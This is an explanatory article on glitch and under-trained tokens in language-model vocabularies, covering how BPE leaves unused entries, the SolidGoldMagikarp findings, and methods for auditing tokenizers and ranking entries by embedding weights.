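# Unused vocabulary entries in language models, their costs and their security risks

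## What a tokenizer's vocabulary is and how entries go unused

A large language model continues a passage by computing a probability for every piece of text that could come next, picking one, and repeating. These pieces, called tokens, come from a fixed list, the model's vocabulary. Each token is a string of characters or bytes, anything from a single letter to a long word. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits incoming text into tokens. Developers usually build the tokenizer from one sample of text, then train the model, often on different text.

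Some entries occur rarely or never in the model's training text, so the model learns little or nothing about them. These unused entries take up room in the vocabulary that more frequent strings could fill, and text that contains one can make the model misread the input, produce rambling output or fail. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) looked for such entries in two dozen openly released models, with vocabularies from 32,000 to 256,000 entries, and found some in every one.

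### From text to token IDs

The tokenizer replaces each token with a number, its token ID. In the tokenizer of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, " is" has the ID 318, " at" has 379 and " the" has 262, as *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) shows. The space is part of the token, so " the" and "the" are separate entries. Common words have their own entries, while the tokenizer splits rarer words into several tokens. It splits numbers in no obvious pattern; for example, 127 is one token and 677 is two.

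The usual way to build a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding (BPE). It starts from single characters or bytes, counts every adjacent pair in a sample of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new entry, and counts again, until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose. Each joining is a merge rule. Take a corpus that consists of "owl" five times, "own" three times and "fez" four times:

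| Step | Most frequent pair | New entry | Corpus afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | o w l (5), o w n (3), f e z (4) |
| 1 | o + w, 8 times | ow | ow l (5), ow n (3), f e z (4) |
| 2 | ow + l, 5 times | owl | owl (5), ow n (3), f e z (4) |
| 3 | f + e, 4 times (level with e + z; the earlier pair wins) | fe | owl (5), ow n (3), fe z (4) |
| 4 | fe + z, 4 times | fez | owl (5), ow n (3), fez (4) |

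The vocabulary now holds seven letters and four longer entries. "ow" is still used in "own", but "fe" is unused because every "fe" in the corpus has been merged into "fez". BPE never deletes an entry, so "fe" keeps its ID. A model trained on this corpus will never receive the "fe" token during training, but it will receive it when a user types "fee".

The tokenizer splits new text by applying the merge rules in the order BPE learned them, not by searching for the longest match. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, a forum post of September 2024, gives an example from GPT-2 in which the misspelling " practitionerr" becomes " practition" plus "err", although " practitioner" is also in the vocabulary. IDs follow the order of learning, so the rule for "err" (8056) applies before the rule for " practitioner" (32110) and uses the "er" that " practitioner" needs.

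Developers also add some entries by hand. These special tokens mark structure, such as the end of a speaker's turn, and typically bypass the normal splitting of text. The beginning-of-sequence marker is the special token placed at the start of an input.

### Input rows and output rows

Inside the model, each entry corresponds to two vectors. The input row represents the entry when the model reads it; in the smallest GPT-2 it is a list of 768 numbers. The network turns the input rows of a passage into a single vector *h* that summarises what should come next. To score entry *i* as the next token, the model multiplies *h* with that entry's output row *u_i*, and converts the scores into probabilities:

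p_i = exp(u_i · h) / Σ_j exp(u_j · h)

Training updates the two rows differently. An input row gets a learning signal only when its entry occurs in the input. If the entry never occurs, the row stays at its random starting value, unless the developer uses weight decay, which shrinks weights towards zero during training. An output row takes part in every prediction, because every entry appears in the sum. When entry *i* is the wrong answer, a plain gradient step moves its output row by −η · p_i · h, where η is the learning rate, and so lowers its score. An entry that is never the right answer receives only updates that lower its score. As input, such an entry is therefore close to noise, and the model has learned quite reliably not to output it.

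Some models, including GPT-2, use tied embeddings, meaning that each vocabulary entry has a single vector for both input and output. In these models, training updates that lower an unused entry's output probability also change its input vector, so the vector does not stay at its initial value.

### The SolidGoldMagikarp discovery

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found these entries by accident while developing a way to generate prompts that make a model produce a chosen output. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) describes how they grouped the vectors of GPT's vocabulary into clusters and looked up the entry nearest each cluster's centre to see what the cluster meant. Most clusters made sense, but the same few nonsensical strings kept turning up nearest their centres, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint".

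Rumbelow and Watkins found that these vectors lay close to the average of all 50,257 entries, after first guessing wrongly that they were unusually short. In GPT-J, an open model that uses GPT-2's tokenizer, " SolidGoldMagikarp" was 0.063 from the average, while a typical entry was about 1.0 away. The next day, in a follow-up titled *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), they reported that in the largest GPT-2 the odd strings instead tend to lie as far from the average as possible. They suggested that the vectors had hardly moved from their starting values, which would differ between models.

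Rumbelow and Watkins searched the web for the strings, found nothing substantial, and asked ChatGPT. It repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182". They then tried twelve wordings of the same request ("Please can you repeat back the string...") on an instruction-following version of GPT-3. Some answers were evasions, such as "I can't hear you". Others substituted a different word or spelled out nonsense letter by letter, and the reply to "StreamerBot" was "You're a jerk." Answers to the same prompt also varied between runs, even at temperature 0, where a model always takes the most probable token and should repeat itself exactly. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several continuations were almost equally probable, so tiny rounding errors affected which one was chosen. The substitutes depended on the model. *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?*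 (2023), a Twitter thread from days before the first post, reports that text-davinci-002 answered "disperse" and text-davinci-003 "distribute", reliably enough to help identify the base model behind an instruction-tuned one.

To find out how many such entries there were, the two ran all 50,257 through a repetition prompt, discarded those that GPT-3 could repeat, and gave the remaining few thousand to ChatGPT in lists of fifty, which left 374. They judged about 133 "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". The second group is mostly the endings of familiar words: ChatGPT repeats "bsite" as "website" and "ignty" as "sovereignty", presumably because those letters rarely appear alone.

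They acknowledged that the boundary between the groups was a matter of judgement. A smaller test in the follow-up is cleaner because it has controls. Rumbelow and Watkins showed three models three examples of a string followed by its copy, then asked for a copy of the test string. GPT-J copied only 17 of 85 odd entries, but all 100 English words and all 100 nonsense strings. The nonsense strings are as unfamiliar as " SolidGoldMagikarp", but the tokenizer builds them from pieces that the model has seen many times, so the problem lies with the single entry and is not caused by unfamiliar spelling alone. The largest GPT-2 copied 43 of the 85 odd entries, despite being a smaller model than GPT-J.

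The post *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traces several of these strings to Reddit users who spent years on r/counting, a forum whose members post ever larger whole numbers. Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* identifies one of them, davidjl123, who has 163,477 posts there, as the likely source of the entry " davidjl". Other strings come from the page code of online shops and the log files of games such as Minecraft and Kerbal Space Program.

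OpenAI seemed to have patched ChatGPT by 14 February 2023, but the same kind of fault appeared in later models. Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, points to two Chinese models that, when asked to repeat " Nameeee", responded as if it were an emoji or a mathematical expression.

### Why entries go unused

Apart from vocabulary size, a mismatch between the tokenizer's training text and the model's best explains a large number of unused entries in Land and Bartolo's results. GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 both used GPT-2's tokenizer but trained on different text. Both have clearly more under-trained entries than GPT-2 itself, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" is on the confirmed list for the two newer models but not for GPT-2. GPT-NeoX has a vocabulary of the same size, but its developers trained the tokenizer and model on one dataset, The Pile, and it has very few under-trained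 entries (10 confirmed, against 200 in GPT-J). OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, used the GPT-NeoX tokenizer but trained on other text and ended up with 178, which suggests that the low count in GPT-NeoX is not simply due to a better-made tokenizer. These models differ in more than their data, so this is not a controlled experiment, but both tokenizers had more under-trained entries when reused in models trained on other text.

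Rumbelow and Watkins proposed that OpenAI built GPT-2's tokenizer from raw scraped web pages and then trained its models on more carefully selected text. Counts in *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* partly support this, since " SolidGoldMagikarp" never occurs in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training text. But a recreation can't establish what the original contained, and the post itself describes deliberate exclusion as an unlikely explanation for most entries of this kind. Some suspect a similar mismatch in GPT-4o, whose newer vocabulary contains strings that seem to come from Chinese advertisements. In *Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens*, a commenter from outside OpenAI estimated that about a third of the Chinese entries were spam and guessed that OpenAI had built the vocabulary before cleaning its text.

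Even when the tokenizer and the model are trained on text from the same source, the two datasets can differ if the developer cleans them differently. In GPT-2, the tab and carriage-return characters appear untrained, which Land and Bartolo take as a sign that such characters were handled differently in training than in later use.

BPE can also produce unused entries without any mismatch. Real vocabularies contain many fragments like the "fe" of the toy corpus. GPT-2's, for example, contains "Nitrome" (ID 42066), " TheNitrome" (42089) and " TheNitromeFan" (42090). BPE had to create " TheNitrome" to build " TheNitromeFan", and the very next merge absorbed it. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* reports "Nitrome" in eight OpenWebText files and the other two entries in none. "Nitrome" probably appears there because it is the name of a game studio. If a fragment's ID is right next to that of a longer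 entry containing it, the fragment probably never appeared outside that entry.

Ordinary words leave fragments in the vocabulary too. " practition" occurs in 13 files, while " practitioner" occurs in 9,942 and " practitioners" in 14,646. These occurrences of " practition" are mostly misspellings, broken lines and the rare word "practitioning". The vocabularies of GPT-4 and GPT-4o contain the same fragment, so it is evidently not an accident of one dataset.

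BPE counts occurrences regardless of how many documents they come from, so a single repetitive file can create an entry. This is usually hard to prove because few developers publish the text behind their tokenizers, but the developers of StarCoder2, a family of models for program code, did. Land and Bartolo traced several of its long under-trained entries to one document, which repeats "Lorem ipsum" text without spaces to show how long a Java variable name can be. Another file, a list of Wordle solutions sorted by dialect, added "Ostschwizertütsch" and other words connected with Swiss German to the vocabulary.

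GPT-2's vocabulary has entries for runs of "ÃÂÃÂ", a garbled sequence that commonly appears when text passes through the wrong character encoding. The runs double in length, as one would expect when BPE keeps joining two copies of its latest entry. *glitch token catalog almost a full clear*, a companion post that traces the sources of GPT-2's odd entries, attributes the longer entries to a single website with hundreds of thousands of these characters in old comments.

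Manually added entries can also conflict with a tokenizer's existing rules. Cohere manually added more than 1,400 emoji to the vocabulary of its Command R model, but the tokenizer never produces these entries. Decoding one into its emoji and then tokenizing that emoji gives a different ID. Land and Bartolo found that, judging by their weights, all of these entries are untrained. Changing the rules can also leave older entries unused. Stability AI adopted an OpenAI tokenizer for StableLM2 and added a rule that splits numbers into single digits, so the inherited entries for multi-digit numbers are no longer used.

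Finally, developers leave some entries empty on purpose. GPT-J has 143 dummy entries, added only to bring its vocabulary from 50,257 to 50,400, which divides more conveniently. Other models keep spare special tokens so that someone can later adapt the model to a new task without altering the tokenizer. AI21's Jamba model has 1,542 untrained special tokens, over two percent of its 65,536-entry vocabulary. Its only special token that shows signs of training is the one that marks the start of a text.

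### Untrained, under-trained, unreachable and glitch tokens

Writers on this subject use several terms interchangeably. Land and Bartolo's abstract, for instance, describes glitch tokens by their training data, as entries nearly or entirely absent from it, while Rumbelow and Watkins identified theirs by how the models behaved. The two criteria overlap heavily, but an auditor who treats them as one will misclassify some entries, because an entry can meet either criterion without meeting the other.

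An untrained token is one that never occurs in the model's training text. An under-trained token occurs there, but too rarely for the model to learn it. Because most training text is not public, Land and Bartolo call a token untrained only when there is clear evidence that it never occurred. An unreachable token is one that the tokenizer never produces from any text, which anyone can check without running the model. A glitch token makes the model behave wrongly when it appears in the input, regardless of how often it occurred in training.

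| Entry | Does the tokenizer produce it? | Occurrence in training text | Behaviour as input |
|---|---|---|---|
| " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J | Yes | Little or none, judging by its weights | Glitch |
| Hand-added emoji in Command R | No | None, judging by their weights | Text cannot trigger them |
| Over 200 combinations of spaces and line breaks in OLMo | No | Many did occur | Text cannot trigger them |
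| " volunte" in GPT-2 | Yes | 34 of 20,610 files in the recreated data | Normal |
| ".[" in GPT-2's vocabulary | Yes | 20,604 of 20,610 files in the recreated data | On the glitch list for GPT-3 and ChatGPT |

The OLMo row looks contradictory because a token that no text can produce should never reach the model. Part of the explanation is that the software library that runs the tokenizer has changed since the training data was tokenized. Special entries for runs of several spaces now take precedence over the combinations, which makes the combinations unreachable today, but the training data evidently contains many of them as single tokens.

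The entry " volunte", a fragment of "volunteer", appears in only 34 files but behaves normally, so rarity does not always cause misbehaviour. The entry "ortunately", which appears in 14 files, does behave like a glitch token, according to *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*. Two entries are too few to show how rare an entry must be before it misbehaves, and *SolidGoldMagikarp III* describes degrees of glitchiness with no obvious cutoff.

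By contrast, ".[" is very common but is still on the glitch list. This example calls for some caution because the list rests on tests of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, while the counts come from a recreation of GPT-2's data, and *SolidGoldMagikarp III* calls the punctuation entries borderline. *glitch token catalog almost a full clear* conjectures that context matters as well as frequency, and that a model learns to give little weight to an entry that doesn't help predict what follows, however often it occurs.

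Whether an entry is a glitch token also depends on the model. GPT-2, GPT-J and Phi-2 share the entry " SolidGoldMagikarp" with the same ID, but it failed Land and Bartolo's prompting test only in GPT-J and Phi-2. Glitch tokens found in one model are therefore candidates in other models that use the same tokenizer, but they still need to be tested in each one.

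## Checking the tokenizer without running the model

Without running the model, an auditor can identify entries that no text can produce and catch several kinds of configuration error. This takes only the tokenizer's files, the header of the weight file and a sample of text. These checks can't determine how often an entry occurred in training.

### Decoding and re-encoding each ID

The round-trip test decodes each ID to text and then tokenizes that text. An entry passes if the result is the same single ID. Land and Bartolo classify entries that fail as unreachable. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) applies the test to models that turn text into vectors, and defines entry x as unreachable if D(x) succeeds and E(D(x)) ≠ x, where D is decoding and E is encoding.

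The toy vocabulary built from "owl", "own" and "fez" can show both outcomes. IDs 0 to 6 are the letters o, w, l, n, f, e and z, and IDs 7 to 10 are "ow", "owl", "fe" and "fez". Suppose a developer adds "no" (11) and "now" (12) by hand and puts the merge rules n + o and no + w at the end of the list.

| ID | Decoded text | Merge that applies | IDs that come back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | fe | f + e | 9 | Pass |
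| 12 | now | o + w | 3, 7 ("n", "ow") | Fail |

The rule o + w comes first in the list, so it merges the "o" with the "w" before n + o can apply. "no" and "w" are therefore never adjacent, and the tokenizer can't build "now". The entry "fe" passes the check although it never appears in the tokenized corpus, so a pass only means that some text can produce the entry.

*Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE* (Didenko, 2026) describes a real conflict of this kind. A tokenizer made for Ukrainian builds "країн" ("of countries") from "краї" and "н". In the tokenizers of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, an earlier rule joins "ї" and "н" first. Copying the Ukrainian rule into either tokenizer adds an entry that merging can never produce.

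If an entry fails this test, no text can produce it, even though the test looks at each entry in isolation. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (Purason, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) points out that merges are local, so if some longer text produced the entry, the same merges would also produce it from the entry's own string. A pass is weaker evidence because most tokenizers first cut text into pieces, roughly words and runs of punctuation, in a step called pre-tokenization, and then merge only within each piece. An entry that spans a cut never occurs, even if its merge rules work.

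One setting, called `ignore_merges` in Hugging Face's tokenizer software, can hide failures. When it is on, the tokenizer looks up each whole piece in the vocabulary before merging and outputs its ID immediately if it finds a match, so any entry that forms a complete piece passes automatically. Llama 3, Mistral Nemo, GPT-OSS and Nemotron 3 all do this by default. With the setting off, Purason and colleagues found 588 entries in Meta's standard Llama 3 tokenizer that merging can't produce. Some of these still occur in practice as whole pieces, but never as part of a longer piece.

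Didenko copied merge rules from a newly trained Ukrainian tokenizer into Nemotron's without resolving the conflicts. Merging then failed to produce 4,513 of the 28,134 inserted entries (16%), but with the shortcut on, every inserted entry that decodes to valid text passed the test. Because the shortcut can hide such failures, an auditor should run the test with it on and off and report both results.

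Special tokens may fail this test by design, because many applications stop users from typing them, so Land and Bartolo list them separately. A different test with almost the same name encodes a text and checks that decoding restores it. *TokEval* (2026), a suite of tokenizer measures, uses this second test to detect lost or altered characters. The second test can't reveal unreachable entries, because it only involves entries that the tokenizer produces.

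### Entries made of bytes

Unicode assigns a number to every character, and UTF-8 stores that number as one to four bytes. The ASCII characters, which include the English letters, digits and common punctuation, take one byte each, from 0x00 to 0x7F in base-16 notation. For all other characters, the first byte starts with the bits 110 if the character takes two bytes, 1110 if it takes three and 11110 if it takes four, and every later byte starts with 10. The "hugging face" emoji, for example, is the four bytes F0 9F A4 97.

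Thirteen of the 256 possible byte values never occur in valid UTF-8. The bytes 0xF8 to 0xFF would start sequences of more than four bytes, which UTF-8 doesn't allow, and 0xF5 to 0xF7 would start characters numbered above Unicode's upper limit. The bytes 0xC0 and 0xC1 could only start two-byte versions of ASCII characters, which already have a one-byte form. If a vocabulary has an entry for every byte, these thirteen are almost certainly untrained, so an auditor can use them as a reference when later ranking entries by their weights.

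Some vocabularies contain exactly the 243 bytes that can occur in valid UTF-8. Leaving out more can cause trouble. StarCoder2 also lacks 0xF1, which no currently assigned character needs, but such bytes turn up on web pages. When the input contains one, the tokenizer replaces it with its end-of-text marker.

The Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral tokenizers contain duplicate entries for ASCII characters. They use byte entries as a fallback for characters without an ordinary entry, and their developers included all 256 bytes. A letter such as "A" already has an ordinary entry, so the tokenizer never needs the fallback byte 0x41. The round-trip test catches this because the byte entry decodes to "A", which then encodes to the ID of the ordinary entry.

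The test doesn't work for partial UTF-8 entries, which contain only some of a character's bytes. The first three bytes of the emoji above, for instance, don't form valid text, so there is nothing to re-encode. A strict decoder reports an error, but *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) warns that many packages, including Hugging Face's Transformers and OpenAI's tiktoken, suppress this error. They may drop the bytes or substitute a replacement character. The test then re-encodes the wrong string and can flag a working entry as unreachable.

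Land and Bartolo therefore exclude partial entries from the unreachable class. Purason and colleagues include them by testing the entry's raw string instead of decoded text. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* needed a custom BPE program for this kind of byte-level test, because the Transformers library has no methods for working directly with byte strings.

Many partial entries are useful. GPT-OSS has one that consists of a space and the byte D0, the first byte of many Cyrillic letters, and BPE uses it to build " а", " б" and " м". *TokEval* therefore doesn't count partial entries as defects in themselves. Other partial entries are probably leftovers like "fe", since BPE also builds multi-byte characters in steps. Telling useful entries from leftovers requires counts or the model's weights, and is worth doing because some attacks also use partial entries.

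### Rows without a vocabulary entry

The next check compares the number of entries in the tokenizer with the number of rows in the weight file. An auditor doesn't need the weights themselves, because the file's header lists the dimensions of every table. Singkul (2026) measured 1,244 models this way in *The Vocabulary Tax*.

A model's embedding matrix often has more rows than its tokenizer has entries. Land and Bartolo count 50,277 tokens in GPT-NeoX and 255,029 in Command R, while Singkul lists vocabulary sizes of 50,432 and 256,000, which are 155 and 971 higher. Both of Singkul's numbers are multiples of 128, which suggests padding like that in GPT-J. But some surplus rows may belong to special tokens that the tokenizer file doesn't list, so Singkul keeps the surplus rows when he trims a vocabulary.

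Padding rows take up memory, but no text can reach them, so they don't belong in a count of under-trained entries. Reserved special tokens need more attention because some tokenizers accept their names as ordinary input, so a user can reach an untrained row by typing the name. A tokenizer ID with no embedding row is an error because the model has no vector to look up.

### Counting entries in a sample of text

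An entry can be reachable but hardly ever occur. Purason and colleagues extended Llama 3's tokenizer with 32,000 entries for each of 70 languages by continuing BPE on text in that language. All the new entries passed the round-trip test, but on average 7.1% of them didn't occur in 10,000 documents in the language. An auditor can find such entries by tokenizing a sample of text and recording which entries appear. The share that appears is the vocabulary's utilization.

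*BHARATI* (Kumaresan, Muruganantham and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of a tokenizer's entries that appear in a sample of text. The BHARATI tokenizer has 32,000 entries and was built for English and six Indian languages. A sample of 100,000 tokens per language contained 81.4% of its entries, compared with 58.7% of the entries of mBART, a multilingual model, and 34.2% of GPT-2's.

Six of the seven languages use scripts for which GPT-2 has very few entries, and Kumaresan and colleagues say most of the entries missing from the Indian-language text are parts of English words. Their result therefore doesn't show that two thirds of GPT-2's vocabulary is waste. When Land and Bartolo tested the 999 most suspicious entries in the largest GPT-2, they confirmed 67 as under-trained.

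The sample is also small. An entry that occurs once per million tokens has about a one in ten chance of appearing in 100,000 tokens, but would occur around a million times in a training run of a trillion tokens. *BHARATI* describes the tokenizer's 5,952 missing entries as rare strings that do occur in the training data, but then treats them as rows that get no updates in training. These descriptions are consistent only if the model and the tokenizer were trained on different text.

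A larger sample in the right languages can give a very different result. *Separate Before You Compress* (2026) tested a tokenizer for Sinhala and Devanagari, the script of Hindi, on 1.5 million sentences. Only 1,394 of its 128,001 entries, about 1%, didn't appear. The tokenizer is also different, so the contrast with BHARATI can't be attributed to the sample alone.

Singkul's experiments separate the two effects better because he varied the amount of text for a fixed tokenizer. His method keeps the entries that appear in a sample, along with special tokens, single characters and the fragments needed to build longer entries. The share of GPT-2's entries outside this set fell from 90.5% with 1,000 lines of Thai to 79.1% with 15,000. For Gemma's much larger vocabulary, the share fell only from 92.1% to 88.5%. Most of those entries are strings from other languages, so more Thai text won't make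 them appear.

The number of entries that appear exactly once indicates whether the sample is large enough. If the sample has N tokens and N₁ such entries, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next token is a new entry is N₁/N. For example, if 4,000 entries appear once in a sample of 200,000 tokens, about 2% of further tokens from the same source should be entries missing from the sample.

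Singkul used a version of this estimate to predict how often a trimmed tokenizer would split new text differently. Across 300 tests, the predictions correlated with the measured rates at 0.996. About 4,000 lines or fewer were typically enough to bring the rate down to 1% for Arabic, Korean or Russian, but English web text needed about 190,000. The estimate depends on the new text being of the same kind. The rate was typically 1.7 times as high on translated news and Wikipedia text.

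Utilization is most useful for comparing tokenizers of the same size on the same text. If an entry is missing from a large, varied sample, it is reasonable to suspect that it never occurred in the model's training data, but only that data can confirm it.

### Faults in released tokenizers

Land and Bartolo's checks turned up configuration faults in five model families. The last column gives the outcome as they reported it in 2024.

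| Model | Fault | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Command R | Over 1,400 hand-added emoji entries are unreachable | No fix reported |
| Gemma | Pre-tokenization split the special tokens for HTML tags, which made them unreachable | Google released a fix |
| Yi | Same fault with HTML tags | Its developer, 01.AI, advises against the "fast" version of the tokenizer |
| OLMo | Over 200 combinations of spaces and line breaks are unreachable | Partly traced to a change in version 0.14 of the tokenizer library; no fix reported |
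| StableLM2 | Multi-digit entries were reachable when they should not have been | Fixed by disabling the "slow" version |

StableLM2's tokenizer has a rule that splits numbers into digits, so its old entries for longer numbers should have failed the round trip. In one version of the tokenizer they passed, which meant that it could still produce them, even though the weights showed that they were untrained. Anyone who used that version could have fed the model untrained entries by typing a number.

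"Slow" and "fast" refer to two programs that are supposed to implement the same tokenizer. Singkul found a similar discrepancy when he compared his rebuilt Llama 3 tokenizer with the one in llama.cpp, a program for running models locally. The two produced the same output for 97.9% of sentences and differed in how they pre-tokenized a few kinds of character. An auditor should therefore test the program and version that the deployed model uses.

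Listing the partial UTF-8 entries can also expose errors in the data. In Command R, several of them came from the English flag emoji, which ends in a string of invisible characters. Land and Bartolo traced these to an open-source program for extracting text from Wikipedia, which converted images of flags into emoji. They submitted a fix, which the maintainers have released.

There is less evidence on newer tokenizers. In a 2026 audit, Didenko found no unreachable entries in his own Ukrainian adaptations of the GPT-OSS and Nemotron 3 tokenizers, even with the whole-piece shortcut off. The adaptations keep 77% and 79% of the original entries. The entries he removed came from Cyrillic, Arabic, Chinese and other non-Latin scripts, so the audit can't rule out unreachable entries in those scripts in the original tokenizers.

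Tokenizers extended for a new language are more likely to contain unreachable entries. The usual method is to train a second tokenizer on the new language and append its entries to the first. In Purason and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral Nemo, between 3.6% and 10.5% of the entries added this way were unreachable through merging, and the share grew with the number of entries added.

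## Ranking vocabulary entries by their weights

When the training data isn't public, a model's weights are the best evidence of how often an entry appeared in training, because training changes the rows of an unseen entry differently from those of a frequent one. An auditor with the weight file can score every entry without running the model and sort the vocabulary from most to least suspicious.

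### Why an unseen entry leaves a trace

At each position in the training text, the model gives the correct next token *c* a probability p_c. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p_c. With the softmax formula for p_c written out, the loss is

L = −u_c · h + log Σ_j exp(u_j · h)

Its gradient with respect to an output row u_i is

∂L/∂u_i = (p_i − 1) h, if *i* is the correct token

∂L/∂u_i = p_i h, if *i* is any other token

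Each training step goes against the gradient, so only the correct token's row moves towards *h*. Over the whole of training, plain gradient descent moves the row of an entry that is never correct by

Δu_i = −η Σ_t p_i,t h_t

where *t* runs over the positions in the text and η is the learning rate. The vectors h_t are the same for every entry. Two entries that are never correct differ only in their probabilities, which early in training are all close to one divided by the vocabulary size, so their rows drift in nearly the same direction. The drift slows down as it proceeds, because p_i shrinks. Most developers train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each coordinate of the step, but two entries with proportional gradients still get almost identical steps.

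Land and Bartolo describe this drift as a movement away from the model's mean output vector, an idea they credit to a 2021 paper by Biś, Podkorytov and Liu. They add that if all the never-correct rows share a direction, the network can give all of them very low scores with one constant vector inside *h*.

GPT-2 shows signs of this. Its last normalisation step adds a constant vector to every *h*, and *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) finds that longer output rows tend to have more negative dot products with that vector. Many of the longest rows belong to rare entries, including the glitch tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins found.

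If the model stores input and output rows separately, only weight decay can change the input row of an unseen entry. In the common form of weight decay, each step multiplies the row by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay rate, so after T steps the row is (1 − ηλ)^T times its starting value. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% of the starting length remains after 100,000 steps and about 0.01% after 300,000. Weight decay shrinks the rows of frequent entries by the same factor, but gradient updates counteract this.

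The difference between separate and tied rows may also explain why Rumbelow and Watkins found the odd strings close to the average vector in GPT-J but far from it in the largest GPT-2. Nothing pushes GPT-J's separate input rows for these strings away from their small starting values, while GPT-2's tied rows drift because they also serve as output rows.

### Cosine distance and row length

Land and Bartolo turn these two effects into two indicators. For the output rows, they take a set of entries that are known to be unused, average their rows into a reference vector u_ref, and compute each entry's cosine distance from it:

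C_i = 1 − (u_i · u_ref) / (‖u_i‖ ‖u_ref‖)

The distance is 0 when two vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. A small distance suggests that the entry may be unused.

Suppose, for example, that rows are two-dimensional and training shifts every never-correct row by (3, 4). Two padding rows start at (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1) and end at (3.1, 3.9) and (2.9, 4.1), so their mean, the reference, is (3, 4). A suspect entry has the row (2.9, 4.2) and a normal token has (4, −3). The suspect's dot product with the reference is 2.9 × 3 + 4.2 × 4 = 25.5. Their lengths are about 5.104 and 5, which multiply to about 25.52, so the distance is 1 − 25.5/25.52, or about 0.0008.

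| Output row | Length | Cosine distance from (3, 4) | Straight-line distance from (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect (2.9, 4.2) | 5.10 | 0.0008 | 0.22 |
| Normal token (4, −3) | 5.00 | 1 | 7.07 |

Both distances separate the two entries. The length of the output row doesn't, since the rows are almost equally long.

The indicator for input rows is the length, ‖e_i‖, where e_i is the input row of entry *i*. A short row suggests an unused entry. This indicator needs no reference set, and Land and Bartolo expect it to be more sensitive than the cosine distance, so they use it to select candidates in every model with separate input and output rows. For models with tied embeddings, they use the cosine distance. The two indicators can disagree about an entry that occurs only as input, such as the beginning-of-sequence marker, because its input row is well trained while its output row drifts like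 that of an unused entry.

The quality of the cosine ranking depends on the reference set. Padding rows beyond the end of the vocabulary and tokens for bytes that never occur in valid UTF-8 are safe choices. Special tokens are riskier. Land and Bartolo often found that tokens they expected to be untrained, such as the one for masked text, had been seen in training, probably because code and guides about language models mention them by name. Before averaging the reference rows, it is worth checking that they point in similar directions.

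A developer can also create a reference by adding dummy entries that never occur in the training data. *MUTANT* (2025), a paper on a method for building multilingual tokenizers, describes doing this with a few entries in small models with tied embeddings. The average of the dummy entries' rows serves as u_ref, and its nearest neighbours are the suspects. In this test, a tokenizer with multi-word entries in the last 10% of its vocabulary produced far fewer suspects than an ordinary BPE tokenizer trained on the same text. The test only counted rows close to the reference and did not check how the models behave when given those entries.

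### The test on OLMo

To test whether the indicators track training frequency, Land and Bartolo used OLMo v1.7, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers shared token counts. They compared each entry's scores with the number of times it appeared in the first pass through the training data. They describe the correlation as strong for all the indicators. It holds for common tokens as well as rare ones, across ten orders of magnitude.

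BPE assigns token IDs roughly in order of frequency, so a high ID is already a weak sign of rarity. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* reports a rank correlation of −0.725 between GPT-2's token IDs and the tokens' counts in 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText. Without a comparable figure for the weight indicators, it is unclear how much they improve on the ID alone over the whole vocabulary.

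To compare the weights with the model's behaviour, Land and Bartolo ran their prompting test, which checks whether the model can be made to output an entry, on all 49,575 testable entries of OLMo. For 191 of them, the probability of being output stayed below 1%. They then looked only at the 993 entries with the shortest input rows, about 2% of the vocabulary.

| Part of OLMo's vocabulary | Entries tested | Confirmed as under-trained | Share |
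|---|---|---|---|
| 2% with the shortest input rows | 993 | 175 | 17.6% |
| The rest | 48,582 | 16 | 0.03% |
| All | 49,575 | 191 | 0.4% |

Testing one entry in fifty therefore finds 92% of the cases. But 818 of the 993 suspects were not confirmed, so a low score is only a reason to test an entry. Other indicators give similar counts of confirmed tokens for OLMo, between 177 and 179, which is why some of Land and Bartolo's results list 178.

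The 2% limit is a compromise between the amount of testing and coverage, and it doesn't suit every model. In Alibaba's Qwen1.5 32B, testing confirmed 2,450 of the 2,966 candidates as under-trained. When tests confirm more than four fifths of the candidates, there are very probably more under-trained entries beyond the limit. An auditor should keep testing down the ranking until confirmed cases become rare. A histogram of the scores can help set the limit, because in most models the under-trained entries form a separate peak near zero.

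### Where the indicators fail

Whether row length works depends on how the developer applied weight decay, which documentation often leaves out.

| Model design | What happens to an unused input row | Indicator to use | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rows, decay on all of them | Shrinks towards zero | Input-row length | OLMo v1.7 |
| Separate rows, decay only on those in the current batch | Stays at its starting value | Input-row length, but the suspects are not near zero | GPT-NeoX, Pythia |
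| Separate rows, no decay | Stays at its starting value | Cosine distance of output rows | OLMo v1 |
| Tied embeddings | Drifts with the output updates | Cosine distance | GPT-2, Command R, Gemma |

In both GPT-NeoX and OLMo v1, unused input rows keep their initial values, but row length is a good predictor of unused entries only in GPT-NeoX. Land and Bartolo don't explain the difference, which may depend on how large the initial values were relative to trained rows. An auditor who doesn't know the training settings can look at the input rows of padding entries. If these are close to zero, the developer applied weight decay to all input rows. Otherwise, the auditor should check that trained rows are clearly longer than unused ones before relying on length.

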